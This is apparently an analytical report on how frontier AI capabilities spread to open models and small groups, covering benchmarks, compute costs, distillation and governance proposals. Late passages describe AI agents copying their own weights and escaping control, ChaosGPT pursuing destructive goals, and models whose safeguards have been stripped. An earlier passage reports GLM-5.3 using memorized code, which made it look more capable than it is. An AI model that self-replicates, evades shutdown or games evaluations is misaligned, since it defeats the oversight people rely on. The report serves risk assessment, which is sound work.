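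How far a small model appears to lag behind the frontier can depend heavily on the benchmark. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond when it came out in August 2025, a level that closed models had reached eleven months earlier. It scored 52% on MMLU-Pro, which put it at least 17 months behind, because Claude 3 Opus had scored 70% in February 2024. The GPQA score alone would have made the model look much closer to the frontier, though the difference does not prove that Tencent tuned the model to GPQA.

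Developers' own comparisons may also overstate how close their models are to the frontier. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But CAISI measured it well below Opus 4.6 on a private programming benchmark that the model could not have seen in training.

Practical tasks also separate models more than exam questions do. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and two closed models from April 2026 show this clearly:

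| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench | Turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

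Part of the reason is that the exams have become too easy. When every model scores above 90%, there is little room left for a better one to stand out. Long tasks also multiply small differences. If a task has *n* steps, all of which must succeed, and a model has the same chance *p* of getting each one right, then

chance of finishing = *p*^*n*

If any mistake ends the attack, a model that gets 98% of steps right would finish a 32-step attack 52% of the time, while one that gets 95% right would finish only 19% of the time. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Real models can repair mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect of errors, but a test of single steps does not measure that ability either.

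The company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular had seen the same progression begin among closed models with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 used code memorized from training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, which makes it look better at finding unfamiliar flaws than it is. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so it is unclear whether this distorts the comparison between open and closed models.

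Even an accurate lag in months does not show how large the gap in ability is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A jump at the frontier widens the gap in ability immediately, but the lag in months grows only as time passes.

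AISI and CAISI also compare release dates, so they measure the lag on the day an open model comes out, when it is shortest. The lag then grows until a better open model appears. All these studies compare open models with closed models that somebody outside the developer could test. Epoch points out that leading companies do not always release their strongest models, so the lag behind the best models inside those companies is longer.

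### Why it can be shorter

Release-day tests can also underestimate an open model, because other people can keep improving it. GLM-5.3 shows how much unused ability further training can draw out of published weights. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model two months after GLM-5.2 and said that every gain came from further training of the same base model. Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 on 100 tasks that involved taking control of a running program, and it succeeded in 4% of them, while GLM-5.2 succeeded in none.

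Anthropic also found that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On this test, an open model nearly matched the April 2026 jump within four months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that the release was dangerous, and Epoch's broader measure of hacking ability gave a longer lag. Still, the result shows that AISI was right not to assume the April models would stay ahead for long.

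Z.ai is a company with its own researchers and chips, so GLM-5.3 does not prove that a small group could have made the same improvements. A small group can more easily build a scaffold, which is software around a model that lets it use tools and divide a task into parts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a set of real programming problems by almost 40%, although the benefit has since shrunk. Scaffolds also work with closed models, so they do not necessarily reduce the lag, but they may let a model already on someone's computer do more next year than it did in its first tests. AISI also did not try to maximize the open models' performance in its July study, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

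The comparison with closed models is also partly artificial for a malicious user. CAISI measured the abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the safeguards around them switched off, an option ordinary customers don't have. Someone whom a closed service would block may get more help from a weaker open model.

### Time to prepare

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, because defenders with the best closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Astra was released in September 2026, so if AISI's range of four to seven months held for it, an open model with similar hacking ability would appear between January and April 2027, and attackers could use it against any weakness not yet repaired. There is no comparable hacking estimate for models that run on a single graphics card.

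The lag helps only defenders who can act within it. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change their methods in a week. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to invest in basic security and AI-based defences without waiting for a particular model to appear.

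Many defenders have no early access to the best closed models, so they too must wait for open models to catch up. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. If he is right, a longer lag gives organisations like his more time before attackers have a stronger open model, but it also leaves them defending themselves with a weaker one.

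## How do falling compute costs and distillation spread capabilities?

Small groups can download models similar to the leading developer's within months because other companies with large budgets catch up and publish their weights. Falling costs alone would not make this possible so soon. Even if the cost of reproducing a $100 million model fell tenfold a year, it would still be about $46 million after four months. Lower costs do help the other companies catch up, and so does distillation, which lets them train on the leader's outputs. Computing costs also determine how much a small group can do with the weights once it has them.

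### Cheaper chips

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, tracked Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. The number of 16-bit operations a chip can do per second doubled every 1.43 years, while launch prices doubled about every five years. Together, these trends suggest that a dollar spent on chips buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year:

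yearly growth = 2^(1 ÷ 1.43 − 1 ÷ 5.03) ≈ 1.4

That is a doubling roughly every two years, the same pace that *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives for AI chips between 2006 and 2021.

Memory has improved much more slowly. It doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so by the same calculation memory per dollar doubles about once a decade. Memory determines which published models small groups can run, so better chips help a company that trains models much more than they help someone trying to fit a finished model onto one card.

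Renting chips became more expensive in 2026. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the hourly price of an Nvidia H100 rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts the rise over the year at 35% for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200. A second iXBT article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), draws on the same market data but gives 54% and 143%. It may have confused the rise over the year with prices relative to normal depreciation, because its lowest and highest figures match the range Asianet Newsable gives for the latter. Both report that prices rose, even for the A100, the old chip behind the $1.80 price used earlier.

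Efficiency may have pushed up chip rental prices, because more people want to rent a chip that can do more useful work. A small group then gets more from each chip-hour but also pays more for it.

### Better training methods

Improved algorithms and data let developers train an equally good model with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. It put 179 models on a common scale, using the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and then had to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, since leading models usually have both.

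To do this, they compared models within each generation of Meta's Llama family, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. On average, multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) raised a model's score by 0.168. Among leading models, better methods alone raised scores by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving is the amount of extra compute that would have produced the same gain:

yearly saving = *e*^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

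The estimate is uncertain because it depends on the Llama generation used. Llama 2 gives a fourfold yearly saving, and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. Across all three generations, the plausible range runs from no saving to a fiftyfold saving.

Ho and colleagues also excluded known distilled models to isolate the effect of a model's own training run. But a company trying to catch up doesn't care whether it needs less compute because of better methods or a rival's outputs. An informal analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 included distilled ones and found that the compute needed to catch up fell 16- to 60-fold a year. For each level of ability, it measured how fast the smallest amount of training compute used to reach that level fell. In one comparison, a newer Alibaba model beat one from seven and a half months earlier, using about an eleventh of the training compute.

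This probably overstates progress in training. Newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and many of them reason at length, which shifts some of the compute from training to running the model. A few doubtful compute estimates can also change the result a lot, and the analysis's 80% range for the following year was 2- to 200-fold. Still, a rate that excludes distillation is probably too low for companies that can use it.

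### Cheaper running

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the price of using a model of a given ability is also falling, by about five- to tenfold a year. They collected prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and calculated the cost of running each model on whole benchmarks. This is fairer than comparing prices per token, because a reasoning model with a low price per token may write many more tokens. They measured how quickly the price fell among the models that offered the best value at the time.

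Part of the fall in prices comes from competition, so the paper also looks at open models alone. Anyone can host an open model, which should keep its price close to the cost of running it. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, the paper attributes a roughly threefold yearly fall to better algorithms.

Prices fell much faster for stronger models. On a graduate-level science test, prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of stronger models may make more use of distillation, or of designs that activate only some of a model's parameters for each token. But the cost of running the benchmarks on each period's new models stayed flat or rose, because those models are larger and reason for longer. A small group can therefore buy last year's capabilities cheaply, but the newest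 remain expensive.

Quantisation cuts the memory a group needs by rounding a model's weights. Suppose the weights in one part of a model lie between −0.75 and 0.75. Four bits can represent 16 values, which can be spaced 0.1 apart across that range. A weight of 0.437 becomes 0.45, and no weight moves by more than 0.05. Recent Nvidia chips can also calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, which makes a quantised model faster as well as smaller.

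Using fewer bits per weight can halve the memory only a few times. Going from 16 bits to 4 halves it twice, and it can be halved at most twice more before each weight is a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that chips can keep getting faster by using ever fewer bits.

### What the rates imply

If the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years

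cost = original cost ÷ *r*^*t*

For a model that originally cost $100 million, this gives:

| Yearly fall | Cost after three years | Time until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $3.7 million | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | $463,000 | 5.1 years |
| 10-fold | $100,000 | 4.0 years |
| 16-fold | $24,400 | 3.3 years |

The disagreement between a 3-fold and a 10-fold annual fall becomes a 37-fold difference in cost after three years. At 60-fold a year, the model would cost $463 after three years, which is hard to believe for anything that originally required a large data centre.

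Two older cases fit the slower rates in the table. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or nearly fourfold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a drop of about threefold a year. Both cases predate the widespread use of distillation from strong models, so costs may be falling faster now.

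Even at the faster rates, a small group that has to train its own model is years behind. The figures also cover only computing. The group would still have to collect the data and know how to run the training, and the leading models would have improved by then.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains a weaker model, the student, on answers from a stronger one, the teacher. It works because training on good answers takes much less computation than finding them by trial and error.

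In the classic version of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its answers. For the sentence "The patient saw the ...", the teacher might give "doctor" a 60% chance, "nurse" 30% and "banana" almost none. A training text contains only one of these words, but the teacher's probabilities also show that "nurse" would have been a reasonable choice, unlike "banana".

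Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. In classic distillation it has two parts:

loss = α × *H*(correct answer, student) + (1 − α) × *T*² × *KL*(teacher at *T*, student at *T*)

The first part, *H*, is the ordinary penalty for giving the correct answer too low a probability. The second, *KL*, measures the difference between the two models' probabilities:

*KL* = sum over all words of *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*)

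Here *p* is the probability the teacher gives a word and *q* is the probability the student gives it. The number α sets how much each part counts. Raising the temperature *T* evens out the probabilities so that the student can learn from unlikely words too. Each model gives every word a raw score *z*, and the word's probability is *e*^(*z* ÷ *T*) divided by the sum of the same expression for all words. Raising *T* also weakens the training signal from the second part, and multiplying by *T*² compensates.

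Closed services usually return text without the full list of probabilities, so people who distil from them use a simpler version:

1. They write or collect questions that call for the skill they want.
2. They send the questions to the teacher and save its answers, ideally with the reasoning.
3. They throw out bad answers, for example by checking a mathematical result or running a piece of code.
4. They fine-tune the student to predict the remaining answers word by word.

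The loss is then the ordinary fine-tuning loss, the sum of −log *q* over every token in the teacher's answer. A group can train this way with standard software and without access to the teacher's weights.

### Two cases from 2025

Distillation can cost very little. In early 2025, a Stanford-led team collected about 59,000 questions, with worked solutions from a Google reasoning model, and chose 1,000 of them. The team then created s1-32B by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on these examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. That is about seven chip-hours, or $21 at $3 per chip-hour.

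Before fine-tuning, the Alibaba model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. After fine-tuning, and with a method for making it reason for longer, it solved 17. Its score on graduate-level science questions rose less, from 49% to about 60%. The $21 covers only the final run, not the other experiments or the base model, which Alibaba had already spent far more to train. The 1,000 examples mostly taught the model to make better use of what it had already learned.

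DeepSeek did something similar on a larger scale. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model too large for ordinary hardware, along with six smaller models fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on the same competition. DeepSeek also trained a model of that size by trial and error, without R1's solutions, and that model scored only 47%.

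A rough estimate of the cost uses a standard rule for training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 7.7 × 10^20 operations. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per H100, that is about 530 chip-hours, or $1,600. A small group could have afforded this, but not the training of R1 or of the Alibaba base models. It didn't need to do the distillation itself, because DeepSeek published the resulting models.

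### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

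Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One such network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' requests. The companies mainly wanted skills in programming, using software tools and reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

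Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

How much the three companies gained is much less certain. Anthropic claims that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but its published evidence covers the number and type of requests, not how much they improved the companies' models. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. Just Security, which supports sanctions against the companies, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the benefit of a distillation campaign. It also discusses the charge that American developers are hypocritical because they trained their own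 models on material scraped from the internet, often in ways that may have broken rules. That is a fair objection to the complaint, but it doesn't affect whether distillation works.

The number of exchanges doesn't reliably indicate how much a model gains. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the total, so they are unlikely to account for most of a leading model's abilities. But they could still help with a specific skill, since s1-32B improved a great deal from 1,000 well-chosen examples.

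If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, DeepSeek's share of the 16 million exchanges would have cost about $4,500, which a small group could pay, while all of them would have cost about $480,000. But turning the answers into a model near the frontier also requires a strong base model and enough chips for further training.

All three companies have published the weights of models they trained, and small groups benefit from large-scale distillation mainly through these releases. A company pays for the teacher's answers and the training, and anyone can then download the resulting model. Anthropic considers it unlikely that such models keep the teacher's safeguards, though people can remove safeguards from open models anyway.

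Anthropic is trying to detect attempts to distill Claude and to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. If this works, it would slow down the companies that publish open models, so small groups would wait longer for new capabilities. It would not prevent distillation from open models such as R1, which a group can run on rented machines without the developer monitoring its use.

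### Do efficiency gains help small actors catch up?

Researchers disagree about whether falling costs will narrow the gap between rich and poor developers. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of more efficient training. More people can afford a model of a given ability (the access effect), and everyone can train a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The richest developers therefore stay ahead and discover new abilities, including dangerous ones, before these reach others. They may pull further ahead if their spending grows faster than everyone else's or if they keep their best methods secret.

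The events of 2026 fit the order that Pilz and colleagues describe. OpenAI's Astra reached the "Critical" level in hacking before any open model, and open models have followed closed ones on hacking tests by some months. There is less evidence that the leaders are pulling away, since the gap on Epoch's index was about as wide in 2026 as in earlier years. However, these abilities spread to small groups mostly through the release of model weights. Pilz and colleagues allowed for this, noting that a developer who releases a model's weights lets everyone else skip the cost of training it.

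Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even someone who trains models on a small budget will eventually come close to the frontier. Their reasoning is that additional compute helps less and less. They compare a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader who also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year. Both benefit from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. If *C* is the compute they both start with, the gap in loss after *t* years is

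gap = *A* × [(3.9^*t* × *C*)^(−0.155) − (14^*t* × *C*)^(−0.155)]

where *A* is a constant. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap must close in the end, but first it widens. With these numbers it is largest after about 3.3 years, when it equals 24% of the loss that more training could have removed at the start. It is still 10% after ten years and falls to about 1.4% after twenty. The small developer may inherit the earth, but a lot can go wrong in the meantime.

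The evidence for this is mixed. Gundlach and his co-authors found that the gap between cheap-to-run models and the best ones had narrowed. But when they used model size as a rough stand-in for training budget, the gap seemed constant or growing. Measurements from 2026 don't settle the matter, because most strong open models come from companies that spend far more than $1,000 on training. The argument also assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and his co-authors are unsure whether it holds for models that learn from their own attempts, as today's reasoning models do.

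A bigger difficulty for small developers is that the best new methods may help them least. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models and removing improvements one at a time. Most improvements cut the necessary compute by less than half, and all those tested together cut it by less than a factor of ten.

The important exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023, the researchers estimated that the first transformers reduced compute needs 352-fold, and that a better balance between model size and data reduced them another 3.7-fold. These two changes account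 for 88% of the gains the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. At small scale, they estimate that all improvements together reduced compute needs less than 100-fold.

If this pattern still holds, the table of falling costs is too optimistic for a small group. A developer who wants to reproduce a $100 million model for $100,000 has to work at a smaller scale, where the same methods may save less. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates from models with at most 29 million parameters to ones thousands of times larger. It also covers progress only up to 2023 and leaves out reasoning training. In 2026, Z.ai improved GLM-5.2 substantially in two months by training the same base model further, a kind of progress the paper did not measure. In any case, someone who downloads a model benefits from methods that work only at large scale without having to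 use them.

Some of the disagreement comes from how people measure the gap. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), from the same MIT group, proves that small-budget models eventually catch up on any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%, but may never catch up on measures without one. The same two models can be compared both ways. If one gets 98% of steps right and the other gets 99%, they have an even chance of finishing tasks of about 34 and 69 steps. If they improve to 99.8% and 99.9%, those lengths grow to about 346 and 693 steps. The better model's lead in accuracy per step shrinks from one percentage point to a tenth of a point, while its lead in task length grows from about 35 steps to about 347.

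The tests of GLM-5.2 showed a similar contrast. It scored close to the best closed models on exams but far below them on turning browser flaws into attacks. This gap in practical skills may not be permanent, because the tests of those skills also have a maximum score and GLM-5.3 has since narrowed the gap.

The risk of misuse often depends more on whether a model is good enough for a particular harm than on how it compares with the best model. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some dangers, such as automating a phishing campaign or guiding a novice through a key step in making a weapon, depend on a fixed threshold of capability. Once a small group can run a model that passes the threshold, the best closed model's lead makes little difference. The lead matters more in a contest with defenders, who can use the better model to repair their systems first.

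## Can a small research group create new dangers of its own?

A research group that means no harm could still create a danger that no company's releases pose. It might train a more capable system than the large developers have, lose control of an agent, or publish work that others misuse. Training a leading model with today's methods costs far more than a small group can afford, but researchers regularly publish work that others can misuse.

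### The case for a cheap breakthrough

Large developers lead partly because today's methods benefit from enormous amounts of computation. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that a different method might not. Its main evidence is the human brain. The cortex repeats roughly the same circuit many times, and its design fits into a small genome. Yet people with this one design learned to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which evolution prepared them for. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, concludes that a powerful general learning algorithm exists and that nobody has yet worked out how to write it down.

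Byrnes guesses that once someone works out how to build a system as capable and as fast as a person, training and running it will take about one gaming graphics card. He estimates that training will take less than a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. A thousandth of that would cost about $5,200, at $3 per chip-hour and 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip.

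He also estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research over at most two years. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train such a system.

Byrnes answers the objection that somebody would already have found this algorithm by pointing out that simple ideas can take decades to discover, and that mathematicians have not proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize. That is a fair reply, but it also means that nobody can say whether or when a small group would succeed. The 30 person-years cover only the work done after the new approach is doing something impressive, and Byrnes thinks most of the work comes before that point.

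The brain shows that such an algorithm is possible, but not that it would run on a gaming card. The gaming-card estimate rests on his view of what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the essay. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think today's language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence.

An algorithm that needs little compute would not necessarily favour small groups for long, since a company with hundreds of thousands of chips could run it too. A small group's advantage would be building a system with it first. Byrnes thinks this could be decisive, because the first system might gain power before anyone could copy it.

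### A treaty that limits research as well as chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with current techniques would lead to human extinction, has drafted a treaty that addresses the possibility of cheap breakthroughs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government currently has the political will to adopt it.

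The table compares the draft's limits with what a small group could afford, using the same chip price and speed as above.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^21 | A small group's budget | $10,000 |
| 10^22 | Above this, training needs approval and monitoring | $21,000 |
| 10^23 | Above this, a ban on further training of existing models | $210,000 |
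| 10^24 | Above this, a ban on all training | $2.1 million |
| 5 × 10^24 | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | $10 million |

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would also have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and five years to reach the threshold for the ban.

Limits on compute would gradually stop working if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. A single invention can also bring several years' worth of these reductions at once, and an approach unlike today's might need very little compute from the start. Home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt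 that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

The draft therefore also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from publishing, teaching or funding prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

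Enforcement would rely on there being few people with the right skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, whom inspectors could interview. But they admit a project with a few researchers and ordinary hardware might escape notice. The training run Byrnes imagines would also fall below the monitoring threshold.

Fine-tuning can make a small model good at one thing for little money. A commenter on *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, a forum post about AI forecasts that leave out open models, gives the example of DeepScaleR, a tiny model that is poor at nearly everything but became competitive with leading models in school mathematics after $4,500 of extra training. The commenter points out that governments could probably detect a $30 billion training run but would have much more trouble stopping researchers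 from spending $4,500.

### What it takes to reach the frontier today

A small group using known methods has no realistic chance of overtaking the large developers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, which is five million times a budget of $10,000. That budget would pay for a thousandth of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120b, which was not OpenAI's best model when it was released.

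The final training run is also the smaller part of the bill. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| Company | Yearly research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

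The companies spent the rest on experiments, artificial training data and models that they never released. A company that follows the leaders can skip some of this because it can see what worked for others, but a group that wants to be first has nobody to copy. Denain and Wu found only weak evidence that followers save in this way, since MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs but Z.ai did not.

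MiniMax's budget was about $140 million, or 14,000 times $10,000, yet the company still did not lead the field. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Inventing a better method is much cheaper than training a leading model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used in the papers that introduced 36 improvements behind two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the improvements would have been possible with eight H100 chips, which cost about $17,500 a month to rent at $3 per chip per hour. A quarter needed almost no training because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Some of these still required many chips for testing.

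These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, and they cover only methods that companies have disclosed for the first stage of training. Among improvements that needed substantial compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical improvement of this kind will take about 10^24 operations by 2028, or about $2 million at today's prices. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, notes that researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully, and so would need less than past experiments used.

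### Training across scattered machines

Small groups could pool their chips over the internet, but machines training one model have to keep exchanging updates to its parameters. For a model with 10 billion parameters at 16 bits each, a full update is 20 GB, which takes about 27 minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. If training took 100,000 steps and the machines exchanged updates after each one, sending them would take five years.

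In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo, a method that lets each machine train alone for hundreds of steps before it shares its changes. With one exchange every 500 steps, the five years fall to less than four days. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on data-centre chips spread over three continents. Training on one trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly an eightieth of the compute behind gpt-oss-120b.

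Better communication lets people combine their chips, but they still need enough of them. If a gaming card managed 50 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would need almost four months to match gpt-oss-120b's training compute. Each card would also have too little memory to hold the model, so the machines would have to split it up and communicate more. Ten thousand volunteers would not be a small group, and they would find it hard to keep the project secret. Combining chips this way is more useful to a company or government that wants to hide a large project in many small buildings, which is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research on it.

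### Could a small group's agent escape control?

A group could lose control of a model it didn't train. AISI has tested whether models could copy themselves to other machines, which requires getting money and computing power, obtaining their own weights, installing them on a new machine and keeping the copy running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the success rate on such tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

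The tests took place in controlled, simplified settings, and AISI judged at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. Doing most of the tasks separately is much easier than doing all of them in order while someone tries to stop you. In RepliBench, AISI's 2025 set of tests, the best models could rent cloud machines and get past simple security to copy model weights, but they struggled to pass computing providers' identity checks and to keep copies running reliably.

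An agent that runs on an open model can download its own weights instead of having to steal them from a well-guarded company. But the agent still needs hardware to run on. A server-class model would need several data-centre chips for each copy, and whoever pays for those chips is likely to notice. A model that runs on consumer hardware could fit on many more machines, but it is also less able to break into them.

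Whether such an agent would spread depends on how many working copies each copy makes before somebody shuts it down. If that number is *R*, then

copies in generation *n* = starting copies × *R*^*n*

Suppose 100 copies of an agent escape, and each makes an average of *R* new copies. If *R* is 0.8, they die out after about 500 copies in total, including the first 100. If *R* is 1.2, the twentieth generation alone has more than 3,800. A small improvement in the model or a small lapse by defenders could turn a nuisance into a serious problem. The size of the group that let the agent out would make little difference.

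AISI's judgment may no longer hold for the best models. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, agents gained access to other people's machines outside a test, but the incident did not show that agents can copy themselves there. Those agents also worked in a swarm and used a more capable model than a small group could have downloaded at the time.

Some people would give an agent harmful goals on purpose. In 2023 an anonymous user told ChaosGPT, an agent built on GPT-4, to destroy humanity. It searched the web for weapons and posted on Twitter, but did no known damage. The forum post on AI scenarios predicts more such experiments. It also argues that forecasters worry about a closed model escaping in one year but ignore open models with the same abilities a year later.

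Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, replied to the post that by then the leading developers would have far stronger systems that could find and stop a rogue open model, though he said he was not confident of this. His answer depends on very fast progress at the frontier and on defenders being free to use the best models everywhere. If progress is slower, or if hospitals and small companies still run old software, a weaker agent could find plenty of machines to run on.

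### Research that others can scale up

A harmless experiment can also help large developers build more dangerous systems. The best example is the transformer, whose inventors trained all the models in their 2017 paper on a single machine with eight chips. According to Barnett, this took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which would cost around $80 at the rental price used above. They worked at Google, so they were not a small group in the usual sense, but a university team could have afforded the computing.

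Those experiments could not have shown the full effect, because the transformer saves more compute at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the saving at about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017, well below their estimate for 2023. If a new method behaves the same way, a university team that tests it on small models will underestimate how much it helps a company with a large data centre.

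Most published improvements do much less. The individual savings from the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested multiply to 21.7-fold, but together the changes saved only 7.9-fold because their effects overlap. Large developers also have many researchers, who would have found some of these ideas without outside help. Still, DeepSeek itself developed only 5 of the 17 improvements that Barnett traced in DeepSeek-V3.

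Knowledge moves less freely from large developers to small groups than the other way. Fogelson and colleagues warn that large developers may keep their best methods secret, which would slow everyone else's progress. If universities publish and companies don't, open research helps large developers more than it helps small groups.

### Modified and misaligned models

Some researchers and hobbyists publish models after removing their safeguards. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper, who studies AI safeguards at MIT, counted about 7,000 such models on Hugging Face. The people who make them may want them for fiction or security research, or because refusals annoy them, but anyone can download the models.

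The number is a poor measure of the added risk because many of the 7,000 are versions of the same few models. Once a model has one version without safeguards, a tenth adds almost no risk, but the first such version of a more capable model adds much more.

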